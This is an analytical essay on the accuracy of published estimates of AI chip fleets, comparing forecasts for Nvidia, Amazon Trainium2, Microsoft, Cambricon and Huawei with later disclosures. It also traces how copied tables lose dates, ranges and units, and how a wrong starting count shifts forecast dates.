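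Another possibility is that the model assigned some Blackwell revenue to Hopper. That would make one count too high and the other too low, as happened, but it can't explain the whole Blackwell gap. Nvidia's compute revenue from February to October 2025 was $111 billion, including $4.6 billion from the H20. Even if all the rest came from Blackwell, adding the $11 billion that Blackwell brought in the quarter before gives a total of about $117 billion. At the middle of Epoch AI's price ranges, about $39,000 per chip for the model's mix of GB200s and GB300s, that would buy just under 3 million chips.

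Nvidia was still selling Hoppers in those months, so Blackwell's revenue must have been lower than $117 billion. The chips probably sold for less than the price in the model, unless Huang was counting some that Nvidia had not yet recorded as sales. Blackwell revenue in the model is roughly $100 billion, which would mean about $33,000 for each of 3 million chips. That is close to the bank HSBC's estimate of $30,000 to $35,000 per GPU in a GB200 superchip. Epoch AI had collected that estimate but gave more weight to the prices of complete racks, minus an allowance for networking. Its possible explanations include that it set Blackwell prices too high and that cheaper variants made up a larger share than it assumed. Those variants are also slower, so if they are the reason, the model's undercount in H100e is smaller than the chip counts suggest.

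Epoch AI already knew Huang's figures when it published the model in January 2026 and had used them to set its Hopper prices, so neither comparison was a blind test. The Blackwell result is more informative because Epoch AI did not adjust the model to remove the 15% gap.

### Amazon's Trainium2

Amazon's case came closer to a real test. In early January 2026, You and colleagues estimated that Amazon had deployed 2.5 million Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, with a "plausible range" of 2 to 3 million. On February 5, in its fourth-quarter results, Amazon (2026) reported "1.4 million chips landed". The estimate was 1.79 times Amazon's figure, and even the bottom of the range was 43% above it. Epoch AI cut its estimate to about 1.4 million on March 23.

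The range that You and colleagues gave had no stated probability, so it was not a 90% interval. Still, readers would normally expect a plausible range to contain the actual figure.

The estimate started from two large Amazon campuses used by Anthropic, one in New Carlisle, Indiana, and one in Mississippi. You and colleagues credited them with 1.3 million Trainium2s and assumed that this was about half of all those in existence:

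total = chips at the two campuses ÷ their share of all Trainium2s

Both inputs were wrong in ways that made the total too high. For New Carlisle, You and colleagues used 1 million chips, which was Amazon's earlier plan for the end of the year rather than a disclosed count. They acknowledged that nobody had confirmed the chips were running, but reasoned that Amazon had very likely bought them by then. Epoch AI later put New Carlisle at about 714,000 chips in late December and the Mississippi campus at about 320,000, a total of 1.03 million.

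If those site estimates and Amazon's 1.4 million are both right, the two campuses held about 74% of all Trainium2s instead of 52%. Overestimating the number of chips on site inflated the estimate by about 26%, and underestimating the campuses' share inflated it by another 42%, which multiply to the full 79%.

Some evidence already supported a higher share. Amazon had said that its revenue from renting out Trainium2s grew 150% in one quarter as the new campuses came online, so at least 60% of the new total came from the increase. SemiAnalysis had also reported that Anthropic was the only large outside customer for the chip and that its needs were much larger than Amazon's own. Evidence for a lower share included Omdia's estimate that Amazon deployed 1.3 million of its own chips in 2024, before either campus opened. But that figure included older models, and You and colleagues thought they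 might account for most of it.

The inflated site count also made a good projection look too low. In early 2025, Morgan Stanley had projected 1.1 million Trainium2s for that year, or 1.4 million if Amazon also used packaging capacity meant for Trainium3. You et al. judged this too low because two campuses seemed to hold 1.3 million between them. After Amazon's disclosure, Epoch AI estimated that about 300,000 of the 1.4 million disclosed chips had arrived in 2024 and 1.1 million in 2025. If that split is right, Morgan Stanley's lower figure was nearly exact, though it was made most of a year in advance.

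Amazon's figure is imprecise. On the earnings call, Amazon said it had landed "over 1.4 million", according to Constellation Research's *Amazon sees $200 billion in capex ahead, AWS sales surge 24%*. The figure is therefore a minimum, though Amazon would presumably have said so if it had reached 1.5 million. The figure also seems to be for early February, about five weeks after the date of the estimate.

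The word "landed" matters more, because it could mean that the chips had arrived or that they were running. Converge Digest's *Amazon Q4 highlights accelerating AWS infrastructure spending* uses "deployed" instead, which assumes the second meaning without evidence. Epoch AI also leans toward the second meaning, because Amazon said in the same sentence that customers had taken up all the capacity. It still uses 1.4 million as its central estimate of chips delivered by the end of 2025, reasoning that the later date and the installation delay push the figure in opposite directions. It suggests an error of perhaps 10% either way.

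The first estimate would look more accurate if chips waited longer to be installed. Amazon was receiving roughly 325,000 Trainium2s a quarter in late 2025, by Epoch AI's revised timeline. If 1.4 million were running and another quarter's deliveries were waiting to be installed, Amazon had about 1.7 million, and the ratio would fall to about 1.45. Two quarters' deliveries waiting would bring the total just inside the range of 2 to 3 million.

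The same release gave "500,000+" as the number of Trainium2s in Project Rainier, the name Amazon uses for these campuses and sometimes for New Carlisle alone. Amazon had already reported nearly 500,000 in October, so the release may only have repeated an old number. If the number was current, even Epoch AI's revised count for New Carlisle could be too high.

Amazon's figure falls near the bottom of the 90% interval around Epoch AI's later site-based estimate, 1.3 to 2.7 million. But Epoch AI made that estimate after the disclosure, so the match can't count as a success for the method.

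The original error added about 720,000 H100e. That is less than 4% of the world total of 20 million, but it almost doubled the estimated capacity of Amazon's Trainium2s. Anyone comparing Amazon with Google or Microsoft would have been badly misled for two months.

### Microsoft's leaked count

On August 17, 2026, the Guardian reported, based on internal documents, that Microsoft had about 2.2 million AI accelerators installed by mid-2026. ServerNews' *Баланс не сходится* (2026), a Russian trade site's account of the investigation, compares this with two outside figures of about 4 million and 6.4 million, which are 1.8 and 2.9 times the reported number. All three figures count physical chips of every kind.

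Both outside figures were calculated from electric power capacity. Microsoft's public statements indicated that it had added 5 gigawatts of data center capacity during its AI buildout, and an internal presentation from 2024 suggested that it already had 5 gigawatts. ServerNews reports that Microsoft should have had about 6.4 million accelerators if all 10 gigawatts served AI. The lower figure starts from evidence that only 1.23 gigawatts served AI in 2024. Adding the new 5 gigawatts gives 6.23 gigawatts, enough for about 4 million accelerators.

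Both calculations allow about 1,560 watts per accelerator. That is reasonable for Microsoft, since it lies between what an installed H100 and an installed GB200 need. The method also works well when the power is known to be for AI, as it was at CoreWeave. But the Microsoft calculation assumes that all of the company's new capacity was for AI. Bloomberg later reported that only about 2 of Microsoft's 12 gigawatts were centered on AI chips, which suggests that this assumption was far off.

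Bloomberg's number does not fit the leaked count perfectly either. Two gigawatts would power only 1.3 million accelerators at 1,560 watts each. Microsoft may have many older chips that use less power, or many AI chips in buildings that mainly house ordinary servers.

Microsoft disputed the Guardian's report, but it is unclear how much of it the company denied. eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026) says Microsoft rejected the newspaper's estimates as inaccurate and based on incorrect assumptions. ServerNews gives a fuller account, in which a Microsoft representative objected that the company uses many kinds of chips, including its own and those of Nvidia, AMD and Intel, as well as other equipment. Microsoft did not identify a specific error. Its objection makes sense as a reply to an estimate made by dividing gigawatts by the power of a typical chip,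 but would be odd as a reply to a count taken from Microsoft's own documents. Neither eWeek nor ServerNews reports that Microsoft denied the 2.2 million figure.

The company has not confirmed that number either, so it is still an estimate, though probably a good one. It may also leave out some chips that an outsider would include. According to ServerNews, the documents may omit some of the data centers that Microsoft runs for OpenAI. The count also covers only installed chips, not those in storage.

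Chips that Microsoft had bought but not yet installed could explain much of the gap for Blackwells. The Guardian estimated from Nvidia's public statements that Microsoft should have about 1 million of them, but according to the documents it had installed fewer than half that many. It seems plausible that Microsoft had bought 1 million by mid-2026. Epoch AI attributes about 21% of Nvidia's data-center revenue to Microsoft, and 21% of the 3 million Blackwells sold by October 2025 would already be 630,000. If Microsoft had bought 1 million and installed 450,000, an accurate estimate of its purchases would be more than twice the installed count in the leaked document.

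The 21% share also offers a rough alternative to the power-based figures. Multiplying it by the 7 million Hoppers and Blackwells that Huang reported gives about 1.5 million chips by October 2025. Microsoft's older A100s, its AMD chips and the chips it bought over the next eight months would probably bring the total well above 2 million by mid-2026. The starting figure of 1.5 million is much closer to the leaked count than either power-based figure is.

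The 2.2 million is a count of chips of different speeds, so it shouldn't be compared with Microsoft's row in a table of H100-equivalents. If 450,000 of the chips are Blackwells with the speed of a GB200, the fleet would equal about 2.9 million H100e with H100s as the rest, or about 1.7 million with A100s. The documents may well contain the mix, but the published accounts don't give enough of it to narrow the range.

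The 2.9 ratio also slightly overstates the analysts' error, because the 6.4 million is a hypothetical figure for what Microsoft would have if all its capacity were for AI. The 4 million is closer to an actual estimate. Its ratio of 1.8 happens to match the Trainium2 case, but the cause was different. The analysts misjudged how much of the Trainium2 fleet they could see and how much of Microsoft's visible power was for AI.

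### Cambricon and Huawei

Cambricon is one of the few listed AI chip companies in China, and its 2025 annual report states how many units it made (127,673) and sold (117,436). Both numbers cover all its products, including small chips for devices outside data centers. To estimate how many were Siyuan 590s, Epoch AI divided the revenue from the small chips by an estimated price of 471 yuan each, which gave about 7,200 units. Subtracting these from total units sold leaves about 110,000 Siyuan 590s. Halving the estimated price would lower that figure by only 7%, to about 103,000.

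Epoch AI names Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan, IDC and SemiAnalysis as its main sources for analysts' estimates of Cambricon's shipments. It quotes no 2025 estimate from any of them, so there is no published estimate to compare with the count derived from that year's annual report. A simple estimate can still be calculated from revenue. Cambricon's data center products brought in 6.48 billion yuan in 2025, and press reports that September put the price of a Siyuan 590 at 60,000 to 80,000 yuan. Dividing the revenue by those prices gives 81,000 to 108,000 chips, which is 27% to 2% below the count derived from the annual report. Large customers probably paid less than the reported price, so an analyst who relied on it would have counted too few chips.

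Analysts had estimated that Cambricon shipped 25,000 to 26,000 Siyuan 590s in 2024. The 2025 report states that production grew by 409.84%, which implies that Cambricon made 25,042 units in 2024. The two figures appear to match almost perfectly, and Epoch AI uses 25,042 as its count of Siyuan 590s sold.

But the match is less convincing than it looks, because the production figure covers every product and some of those 25,042 units may have been small chips. By the same kind of calculation, Cambricon sold about 38,900 units in 2024, so it must have made many of them earlier, and some of those could have been Siyuan 590s. Sales to the largest customer, widely believed to be ByteDance, are better evidence for the estimate of 25,000 to 26,000. They made up 79.1% of revenue, and according to independent reports, ByteDance bought about 20,000 Siyuan 590s, which is 79.1% of about 25,300. The estimate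 may well be right, but the annual report doesn't prove it.

Huawei has disclosed no figure that would settle its Ascend chip count. Estimates for 2025 range from 200,000 (US Commerce Department) to 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). If both measure the same quantity, which is uncertain, at least one is off by a factor of two or more. Estimates for 2024 also differed. Most analysts put Ascend 910B output at 400,000 to 450,000, but the Financial Times reported 200,000.

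SemiAnalysis and Bernstein differ by 15% on the number of chips in 2025, with totals of 805,000 and 700,000, but by more than 40% on computing capacity. SemiAnalysis estimated that 653,000 of the chips were the newer 910C, which is more than twice as fast as the 910B, while Bernstein divided its total equally between the two. Converted at Epoch AI's ratios, SemiAnalysis' chips are worth about 570,000 H100e and Bernstein's about 400,000.

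Epoch AI sided mostly with SemiAnalysis because the firm's work was more detailed and it knows the industry well. Epoch AI estimated 530,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 450,000 to 620,000. Bernstein's and the Commerce Department's figures would both fall below that interval. Epoch AI may be right to prefer SemiAnalysis, but the interval seems too narrow because it excludes two published estimates that no disclosure has shown to be wrong.

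Estimates also conflict for Amazon's older chips, Trainium1 and Inferentia. For 2024, a SemiAnalysis chart implies a total of around 200,000, while Omdia's figure implies about 1 million. Amazon's disclosure about Trainium2 did not resolve this fivefold gap, but the gap matters little because each older chip has only about 30% of a Trainium2's speed.

### How large the errors were

| Case | Estimate | Range given | Later figure | Ratio |
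|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Hoppers, through October 2025 | 4.3 million | None for the total | 4 million (disclosed) | 1.08 |
| Nvidia Blackwells, through October 2025 | 2.54 million | None for the total | 3 million (disclosed) | 0.85 |
| Amazon Trainium2s, end of 2025 | 2.5 million | 2 to 3 million | 1.4 million (disclosed) | 1.79 |
| Microsoft, mid-2026, if 6.23 gigawatts served AI | About 4 million | None | 2.2 million (leaked) | 1.8 |
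| Microsoft, mid-2026, if 10 gigawatts served AI | 6.4 million | None | 2.2 million (leaked) | 2.9 |
| Cambricon Siyuan 590s, 2024 | 25,000 to 26,000 | – | About 25,000 (derived from the annual report) | 1.0 |
| Huawei Ascends, 2025 | 200,000 to 805,000 | – | None | – |

Only the first three rows compare a published estimate with a count that the company itself stated. Their median error is 15%, but that isn't typical, because two of the three estimates come from one model of one company, and the people who built it had seen the company's stated count.

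The size of the error seems to depend on the method. Nvidia reports its compute revenue, and outsiders know its prices to within perhaps 20% either way, so a very large error in an estimate of its total sales is unlikely. For Trainium2 and Microsoft, analysts multiplied or divided by a share they had mostly guessed, and their results were nearly twice the later figures. It seems reasonable to allow for an error of 10 to 20% in an estimate of Nvidia's total sales, and a factor of two in an estimate of one company's fleet that relies on a few sites or on total electric power. These allowances are judgments based on a handful of examples.

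The estimates have no consistent bias that an analyst could correct for. The large errors were all overestimates, but the Blackwell estimate was too low, and dividing Cambricon's revenue by the reported price would also have given too few chips.

Companies also tend to disclose numbers that make them look good. Huang presented his chart to show how fast Blackwell was selling, and Amazon called Trainium2 its fastest-growing chip launch ever. Intel, by contrast, told investors in late 2024 to expect sales of 200,000 to 250,000 of its Gaudi 3 AI chips in 2025. It then wrote off $361 million of Gaudi inventory in mid-2025 and, as far as Epoch AI could tell, did not report Gaudi revenue separately again. An outsider who had believed the guidance would probably have overestimated Intel's sales badly, but the table omits that error because Intel disclosed no figure to measure it against. The tested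 cases may therefore understate how often estimates are too high.

Epoch AI appears most often in the table for a similar reason. It publishes its estimates, methods and corrections, so anyone can find its mistakes. Outsiders can't see the figures that other firms sell to clients, so they can't tell whether those figures are more or less accurate.

These cases also cannot show whether 90% intervals contain the true figure 90% of the time. Well-calibrated 90% intervals miss one time in ten, so a single miss proves little, and the range that missed for Trainium2 was not presented as a 90% interval. Far fewer than 20 intervals have been tested against later disclosures, but if 20 had been, two misses would be normal and six would be strong evidence that the estimators were too confident.

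The largest untested estimate is 3.73 million H100e for Google's TPUs, with an interval of about 20% either way. The method resembles the one that worked fairly well for Nvidia, but outsiders know its inputs less well. If the estimate were too high by an error as large as the one for Trainium2, Google would have had about 2.1 million H100e of TPUs, and the estimated world total would be 9% too high.

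## How a table loses its sources and caveats

Most people see a chip count in a news story, chart or wiki page that repeats someone else's estimate. The original estimate usually has a date, a range, a unit and some account of the method. These copies tend to keep the number and drop some of the rest, and a few introduce new errors.

### A table from late 2024

In late 2024, a post on the forum LessWrong estimated how much computing capacity Microsoft, Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI had. Its author had looked for consistent figures and found none. The post gave a range in H100e for the end of 2024 and a projection for the end of 2025.

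The 2024 figures started from Meta's announcement that it would have 600,000 H100e by the end of the year. Microsoft seemed to buy more from Nvidia than Meta did, so the post put Microsoft's total 25 to 50% higher, at 750,000 to 900,000 H100e. For Google, the author assumed that the company spent twice as much on TPUs as on Nvidia chips and got the same computing per dollar from both, which gave 1 to 1.5 million H100e.

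The projections needed more steps. Reports at the time put Microsoft's purchases of Nvidia's GB200s at between 700,000 and 1.4 million, and the author used 1 million. The author then subtracted 15% for chips that might already be in the 2024 figure, leaving 850,000. At 2.2 H100e each, those chips equal 1.87 million H100e, and adding Microsoft's existing chips brings the total to roughly 2.6 to 2.8 million. The published range was wider, at 2.5 to 3.1 million.

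The author warned that these ranges showed where a plausible best guess might fall, and were not confidence intervals for the true number. Someone could think that any sensible estimate for Microsoft would be between 750,000 and 900,000, and still not be surprised if the true number were 1.2 million. The author also noted that Epoch AI had published similar estimates, but probably from much of the same evidence, so the agreement was not independent confirmation.

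An aggregator site's rewritten version of the table gives a total of "more than 13 million" H100e, which is more than its rows add up to. The four largest holdings sum to between 9.2 and 11.4 million. xAI, with about 100,000 H100s and a projected 200,000 to 400,000 Blackwells, would add at most 1 million, for a total of no more than 12.4 million. Whoever rewrote the table may have added the 2024 holdings to the 2025 totals, which already include them, but this is a guess.

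### How the projections turned out

The table below compares the post's projections for the end of 2025 with later estimates from Epoch AI, in millions of H100e. The later figures for Amazon and Meta come from Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026). Microsoft's later figure is rough because it was calculated by subtracting the other four hyperscalers' figures from 71% of a world total of 20 million. xAI's is an estimate of the chips the company used, most of which it owned.

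| Company | Projection made in late 2024 | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 3.5 to 4.2 | about 5.0 |
| Microsoft | 2.5 to 3.1 | about 3.4 |
| Meta | 1.9 to 2.5 | 2.25 |
| Amazon | 1.3 to 1.6 | about 2.5 |
| xAI | 0.55 to 1.0 | 0.62 |

Two of the later estimates are inside the projected range and three are above it. The later estimates for the four largest companies happen to add up to about 13 million, so the rewrite's total may be close to the truth, though nobody could have calculated it from the rows beside it.

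Part of the difference comes from how Blackwell chips are converted to H100e. The post counted each Blackwell as 2.2 H100e, the best estimate at the time of its value for training, while Epoch AI counts a GB200 as 2.53. Using Epoch AI's ratio would add about 280,000 H100e to Microsoft's projection and raise the top of its range to the later estimate.

The gap for Amazon came mainly from its Trainium2 chips, and the unit explains little of it. The author assumed that Nvidia would supply three quarters of the capacity Amazon added in 2025, which left about 220,000 H100e for Amazon's own chips. The 1.4 million Trainium2s that Amazon later disclosed are equivalent to about 920,000 H100e. The author had quoted Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, as saying that Amazon had asked manufacturers for many more of these chips than planned, but had no number to go with the remark. The author also warned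 that the projections for Google and Amazon were sensitive to this kind of assumption.

The later figures are also estimates, so the comparison can't settle how accurate the projections were. It does show why copying them without their date is risky. "1.3 to 1.6 million at the end of 2025" was clearly a forecast in November 2024, but someone who finds it in a table today, without that date, could easily take it for a count.

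### Lost ranges and wrong labels

Epoch AI's own 2024 estimate also became a chart. Epoch AI estimated that Nvidia sold the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s between the start of 2022 and the middle of 2024, and divided them among customers by each customer's share of Nvidia's revenue. Its inputs were ranges, some of them wide, such as $20,000 to $40,000 for the average price of an H100.

The chart on Voronoi, a site for data graphics, ranks Google at 1.24 million H100e, Microsoft at 660,000, Meta at 400,000 and Amazon at 290,000. It credits Epoch AI and states the period, which many copies don't do. But it has no ranges, and its caption gives Microsoft's 660,000 H100e as "660,000 AI chips".

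The caption also states that Google's total includes 320,000 TPUs. Epoch AI's notes cite a report that Google had deployed "millions" of TPUs, equivalent to about 650,000 H100s, so 320,000 is too low as a count of either chips or H100e.

It does fit Google's Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimated that each of the smaller customers accounted for about 5 to 12% of Nvidia's revenue, which would be 150,000 to 360,000 of 3 million H100e. Voronoi probably labeled the Nvidia part of Google's total as TPUs. If so, the TPUs were the other 920,000 H100e, and the caption understates them by almost two thirds. The total would still be correct, so a reader could find the mistake only by checking Epoch AI's notes.

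News reports changed Omdia's figures for 2024 in similar ways. TechPowerUp's *Microsoft Acquired Nearly 500,000 NVIDIA "Hopper" GPUs This Year* (2024) presented the firm's estimate for Microsoft as "precisely 485,000". Although both articles drew on the same research, TechPowerUp's named ByteDance as the second-biggest buyer, with about 230,000 GPUs, while Windows Central's *Microsoft reportedly acquired the most NVIDIA GPUs compared to its rivals* named Meta, with 224,000.

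Windows Central's headline also paired the 485,000 chips with "$31 billion in expenditure". That works out at $64,000 per chip, above the $40,000 top of Epoch AI's price range. NZ Herald's fuller account shows that Omdia was describing spending on servers in general, and that about 43% of the industry's server spending went to Nvidia. If Microsoft's share was similar, it spent about $13.3 billion on the chips, or $27,500 each, which is a normal price.

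### A misread announcement

The LessWrong post rejected a figure of 500,000 H100s for Meta at the end of 2024. Meta had announced 350,000 H100s as part of its 600,000 H100e, and the author suspected that someone had misread the announcement. The 500,000 may come from adding the 350,000 to the 150,000 H100s that Meta reportedly received in 2023. That would count the 2023 chips twice, because the 350,000 was already a running total. Adding Omdia's 224,000 Hoppers for 2024 to the earlier 150,000 gives 374,000, close to the 350,000 Meta had announced.

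Meta's announcement could also be misread because it did not say which chips made up the other 250,000 H100e. The post assumed they were mostly H200s, with a few Blackwells. But according to Omdia's figures in NZ Herald, Meta bought 173,000 of AMD's MI300 chips in 2024. At the MI300X's 16-bit speed, these would be equivalent to about 228,000 H100e, nearly all of the 250,000.

This affects the post's estimate for Microsoft, which was made by scaling up Meta's total using the two companies' purchases from Nvidia. If AMD supplied 228,000 of Meta's H100e, the same method gives Microsoft about 465,000 to 560,000 H100e of Nvidia chips. Microsoft's own 96,000 MI300s would raise that to between 590,000 and 690,000. But Microsoft's reported purchases (150,000 H100s in 2023, then 485,000 Hoppers and the AMD chips in 2024) add up to about 760,000 H100e, which is within the post's range. The post may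 have reached a reasonable number from a wrong assumption, and readers can't see that assumption in a copy that shows only the number.

### From "over 60%" to 71%

Copies can also preserve a number that its publisher has since corrected. Epoch AI's thread announcing its data on chip owners on April 6, 2026 put the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute at "over 60%". Four days later, Network World reported "more than 60%" in an article that opened with "It's official". Epoch AI's newsletter gave a slightly more exact figure of "about two-thirds", up from around 60% at the start of 2024. Epoch AI now gives 71%, up from 63%.

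The newsletter gives "over 60%" and the current page gives "71%" for the end of 2025. Both name the same five companies. A reader who saw only the two percentages might wrongly conclude that the hyperscalers had gained up to 11 percentage points in a few weeks, or that Epoch AI had added a company to the group.

The likely cause is a correction Epoch AI made on April 15. It had counted Oracle's chips twice, which inflated the world total by about 5% but not the hyperscalers' own holdings. Dividing two-thirds by 0.95 gives 70%, and dividing the earlier 60% by 0.95 gives 63%. Epoch AI does not link the correction to the new percentage, but the arithmetic fits at both dates. The correction also brought the ownership data into line with Epoch AI's separate sales data, so comparing the two totals beforehand could have revealed the error.

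Epoch AI's announcement, where the data first appeared, is still dated April 6 but now gives the figure as "over 70%". Someone apparently edited it after the correction, and the page has no notice of the change. A reader who checked Network World's story against the announcement today would think the journalist had got the number wrong.

Other revisions in Epoch AI's changelog were larger, including an increase in the TPU capacity estimate in January 2026 and a cut to the Trainium2 count in March. A table copied in February would have the new TPU figure and the old Trainium2 figure, but readers couldn't tell this if the table had no date.

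Tech Jack Solutions' *The 71% Figure* then presented the 71% with more certainty than Epoch AI had, calling it a "quantitative fact" and a "measured finding", and "not an analyst model". Epoch AI describes its ownership figures as the medians of models that rely partly on analysts' estimates. According to its methodology, one input is Nvidia's remark that large cloud companies made up "approximately 50%" of its data-center revenue.

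Epoch AI gives no interval for the hyperscalers' 71% share, but missing chips alone could change it by several points. Epoch thinks chips from the designers it leaves out provide less than 10% of the world's capacity. If they provided the full 10% and the hyperscalers owned none of them, the hyperscalers' share would be 64%. If the hyperscalers owned all of them, it would be 74%.

Tech Jack Solutions also dates the figure to April 2026 instead of the end of 2025. The wrong date makes little difference to a share that rose by about one percentage point a quarter, but it would badly distort a count of chips. Epoch AI included Oracle in its definition of a hyperscaler, yet the article presents Oracle's place among the five as the most surprising finding in the data. The published text still contains a note to an operator to verify a link, so it probably didn't get a final check.

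### Citations that lead to the wrong page

A copy may list sources that don't contain its figures. EA Crux Project's wiki page *Compute & Hardware* gives chip holdings for the end of 2024. It puts OpenAI at about 250,000 H100e on average, rising to 460,000 by year-end, and Anthropic at about 360,000. It gives Google 21% of the world's compute and Meta 13%. The page also appears on Longterm Wiki, which cites the LessWrong post and Epoch AI's 2024 estimate as its sources and rates them three and four stars out of five, respectively.

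The numbers come from AI 2027's compute forecast, published in April 2025. Neither of the cited sources counts OpenAI's or Anthropic's chips at the end of 2024, and Epoch AI's data stopped in the middle of that year. The star ratings therefore describe the reliability of pages that the figures did not come from.

The wiki's 13% is Meta's share of all the AI compute in the world. The LessWrong post it cites also has "13%" beside Meta's name, but that figure is the share of Nvidia's revenue that comes from Meta, according to Bloomberg. A reader who checks the citation quickly might therefore think the post supports the wiki's figure.

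The wiki also left out wording that made the original understandable. AI 2027 estimated OpenAI's average of 250,000 from reports of its costs and "expected" the 460,000 because OpenAI was renting more as the year went on. That looks reasonable beside Epoch AI's later estimates of 384,000 and 506,000. For Anthropic, the wiki lists 360,000 H100e "including 400k Amazon Trainium2". The part seems larger than the whole unless the reader knows that 400,000 is the number of chips, equivalent to about 262,000 H100e.

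Amazon probably didn't have that many Trainium2s. Epoch AI later estimated that only about 300,000 had arrived by the end of 2024, across all users. AI 2027, published in April 2025, could not have used this estimate. An editor can update a wiki page, but would not find the claim that needed correcting by following the citations.

The page's world totals also come from different sources. It credits Epoch AI with an estimate of 4 million H100e in mid-2024, but it lists OpenAI at 460,000 H100e and "5% of global supply", which implies about 9 million worldwide at the end of that year. The second total is close to AI 2027's figure of 8.5 million, which counts a different set of chips. A growth rate calculated from the page's two totals would mostly reflect the switch from one estimate to the other.

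Errors like these can lead to circular citation, in which copies of a figure are treated as evidence for it. For example, an analyst publishes an estimate, a wiki copies it but credits someone else, and a journalist takes the number from the wiki. Another analyst looking for support then finds the same number in the original, the wiki and the news story, which look like four sources because the wiki has two web addresses. The citation becomes circular if the first analyst then cites the news story as confirmation.

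There is no sign that AI 2027 or Epoch AI relied on the wiki, so this does not appear to be a case of circular citation. But the wiki still makes the LessWrong post look like independent support for numbers that the post's author never published.

### The internet that doubled every 100 days

In the late 1990s much of the telecoms industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days. Executives at UUNET, a large internet carrier owned by WorldCom, promoted such claims, and the US Commerce Department repeated the figure in a 1998 report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*. That year Kerry Coffman and Andrew Odlyzko, researchers at AT&T, compiled the public data and found that traffic was roughly doubling every year.

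Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.6-fold in a year and 25,000-fold in four years, compared with 16-fold in four years if it doubles every year. The faster rate was about right for a short time in 1995 and 1996. People kept repeating it after it stopped being true, and few outsiders could check it because carriers published little about their traffic. Odlyzko later argued that the myth had helped to inflate the telecoms bubble.

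A government report repeated the claim, which gave it more authority but added no measurement to support it. The same would happen if an official document quoted a chip count from a blog post.

### Whether agreement between tables is evidence

People often defend a compute figure by pointing out that several tables give about the same number. How much this is worth depends on whether the tables could have been wrong separately. Suppose n tables estimate the same quantity, each with a typical error of s (its standard deviation), and the errors of any two tables have a correlation of r. The variance of their average is:

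s²(1 + (n − 1)r) ÷ n

If five tables have independent errors, r is 0 and the variance of their average is s² ÷ 5. Its typical error is the square root of that, about 0.45s. If each table is typically off by 20%, the average is typically off by about 9%.

If r is 0.8, the variance is s² × 4.2 ÷ 5, or 0.84s². The typical error of the average is then 0.92s, or about 18%. Five tables are therefore about as informative as 1.2 independent ones. Adding more would hardly help, because the typical error cannot fall below 0.89s. A straight copy has a correlation of 1 with its original, so it adds no information.

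Shared errors also make the tables look more reliable than they are. If r is 0.8, the tables typically differ from their own average by only about 0.45s, or 9%, because most of the error is common to all of them. A reader who assumed the errors were independent would divide 9% by the square root of five and conclude that the average was typically off by 4%. The typical error would actually be more than four times as large.

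Nobody has measured r for compute tables, and 0.8 is only an illustration. But the best-known estimates for 2024 clearly share sources. The LessWrong post and Epoch AI both used Nvidia's filings, Bloomberg's estimates of its customers and research by SemiAnalysis. Josh You, who works on Epoch AI's chip estimates, also commented on a draft of the post. AI 2027 checked its starting figures against ranges from Epoch AI and described its other sources as "overlapping". One of those ranges put Microsoft and Meta at 150,000 to 600,000 H100e each at the start of 2024, which is so wide that falling in the middle of it was weak evidence of accuracy.

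Some of the agreement also disappears once the dates are restored. Epoch AI's figure for Google, as Voronoi gives it, is 1.24 million H100e, which is within the LessWrong post's range of 1 to 1.5 million. But Epoch AI's figure was for mid-2024 and the post's was for the end of the year. AI 2027 estimates that the world's stock grew from 4 million to 8.5 million H100e during 2024, or by a factor of about 1.46 every six months. If Google's stock grew at the same rate, it would have reached about 1.8 million by the end of the year, well above the post's range. AI 2027's figure for Google, 21% of 8.5 million, is also about 1.8 million.

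The tables disagree about Meta. AI 2027 put Meta's holding at the end of 2024 at about 1.1 million H100e, nearly twice the 600,000 that Meta had announced and that the LessWrong post used. Unless Meta left some chips out of its announcement, AI 2027's figure is far too high. Finding out which chips each source counted would be more useful than averaging the two figures, since neither source supports the average of 850,000.

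## Using estimated and projected counts in a forecast

Forecasters use chip counts to predict, for example, when the world will pass 100 million H100e or how much compute a developer will have in two years. They usually start with a count and apply a growth rate to it. How much they can trust either figure depends on how it was obtained.

### What each kind of figure can support

A forecast can start from a disclosed figure once the forecaster has checked what it measures. A verified figure would be safer, but hardly any exist for private fleets. OpenAI's figure of 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 is a good starting point for predicting its electric power, but a worse one for predicting its H100e, because newer chips perform more computation per watt. Epoch AI cites forecasts that OpenAI would have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, which would mean about three times as much power but about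 four times as many H100e.

Forecasters should treat an estimated figure as a range. For example, Epoch AI estimates that SpaceXAI used 615,000 H100e at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 551,000 to 700,000. A forecaster should run the calculation with the central estimate and with both ends of the interval. If the answer hardly changes, the uncertainty in the estimate doesn't matter for that question.

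A projected figure is evidence about what someone intends. OpenAI's internal forecast for 2027 is "low double-digit" gigawatts. If that means 10 to 12 gigawatts at the end of the year, the company expects its power capacity to grow 2.3 to 2.5 times a year, more slowly than in 2024 and 2025, when it tripled each year. The forecast doesn't show that OpenAI will have 12 gigawatts. Spending plans for the near future are somewhat stronger evidence. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the 2025 amount.

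A forecaster should trace an unsourced figure to its origin or leave it out. A page on Voronoi says the ten leading AI countries "collectively operate" 79 million H100e in 496 clusters. It credits Epoch AI, whose own estimate of all the chips sold worldwide by the end of 2025 is about 20 million H100e. Even 2.6-fold growth in 2026 would bring that total to only 52 million. The 79 million may include planned clusters, but it shouldn't go into a forecast until someone finds the entries that add up to it.

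### How a wrong starting count carries forward

Suppose capacity starts at C and multiplies by g every year. It reaches a threshold T after this many years:

t = ln(T ÷ C) ÷ ln g

If the forecaster's starting count is too high by a factor k, the predicted date is too early by:

ln k ÷ ln g years

The second formula does not include the threshold, so the error in the date is the same whether the threshold is 50 million H100e or a billion. The table below shows the date error for three starting errors. The second starting error is about the size of the error in the first Trainium2 estimate, and the third matches the error in the highest outside figure for Microsoft.

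| Starting count too high by a factor of | Error in the date if capacity grows 2.5 times a year | Error in the date if capacity grows 3.3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1.2 months | 1.0 month |
| 1.8 | 7.7 months | 5.9 months |
| 2.9 | 13.9 months | 10.7 months |

Because of growth, the error in the date is only six months, which is small for a forecast that looks five years ahead, but the predicted quantity is 1.8 times too high in every year of the forecast.

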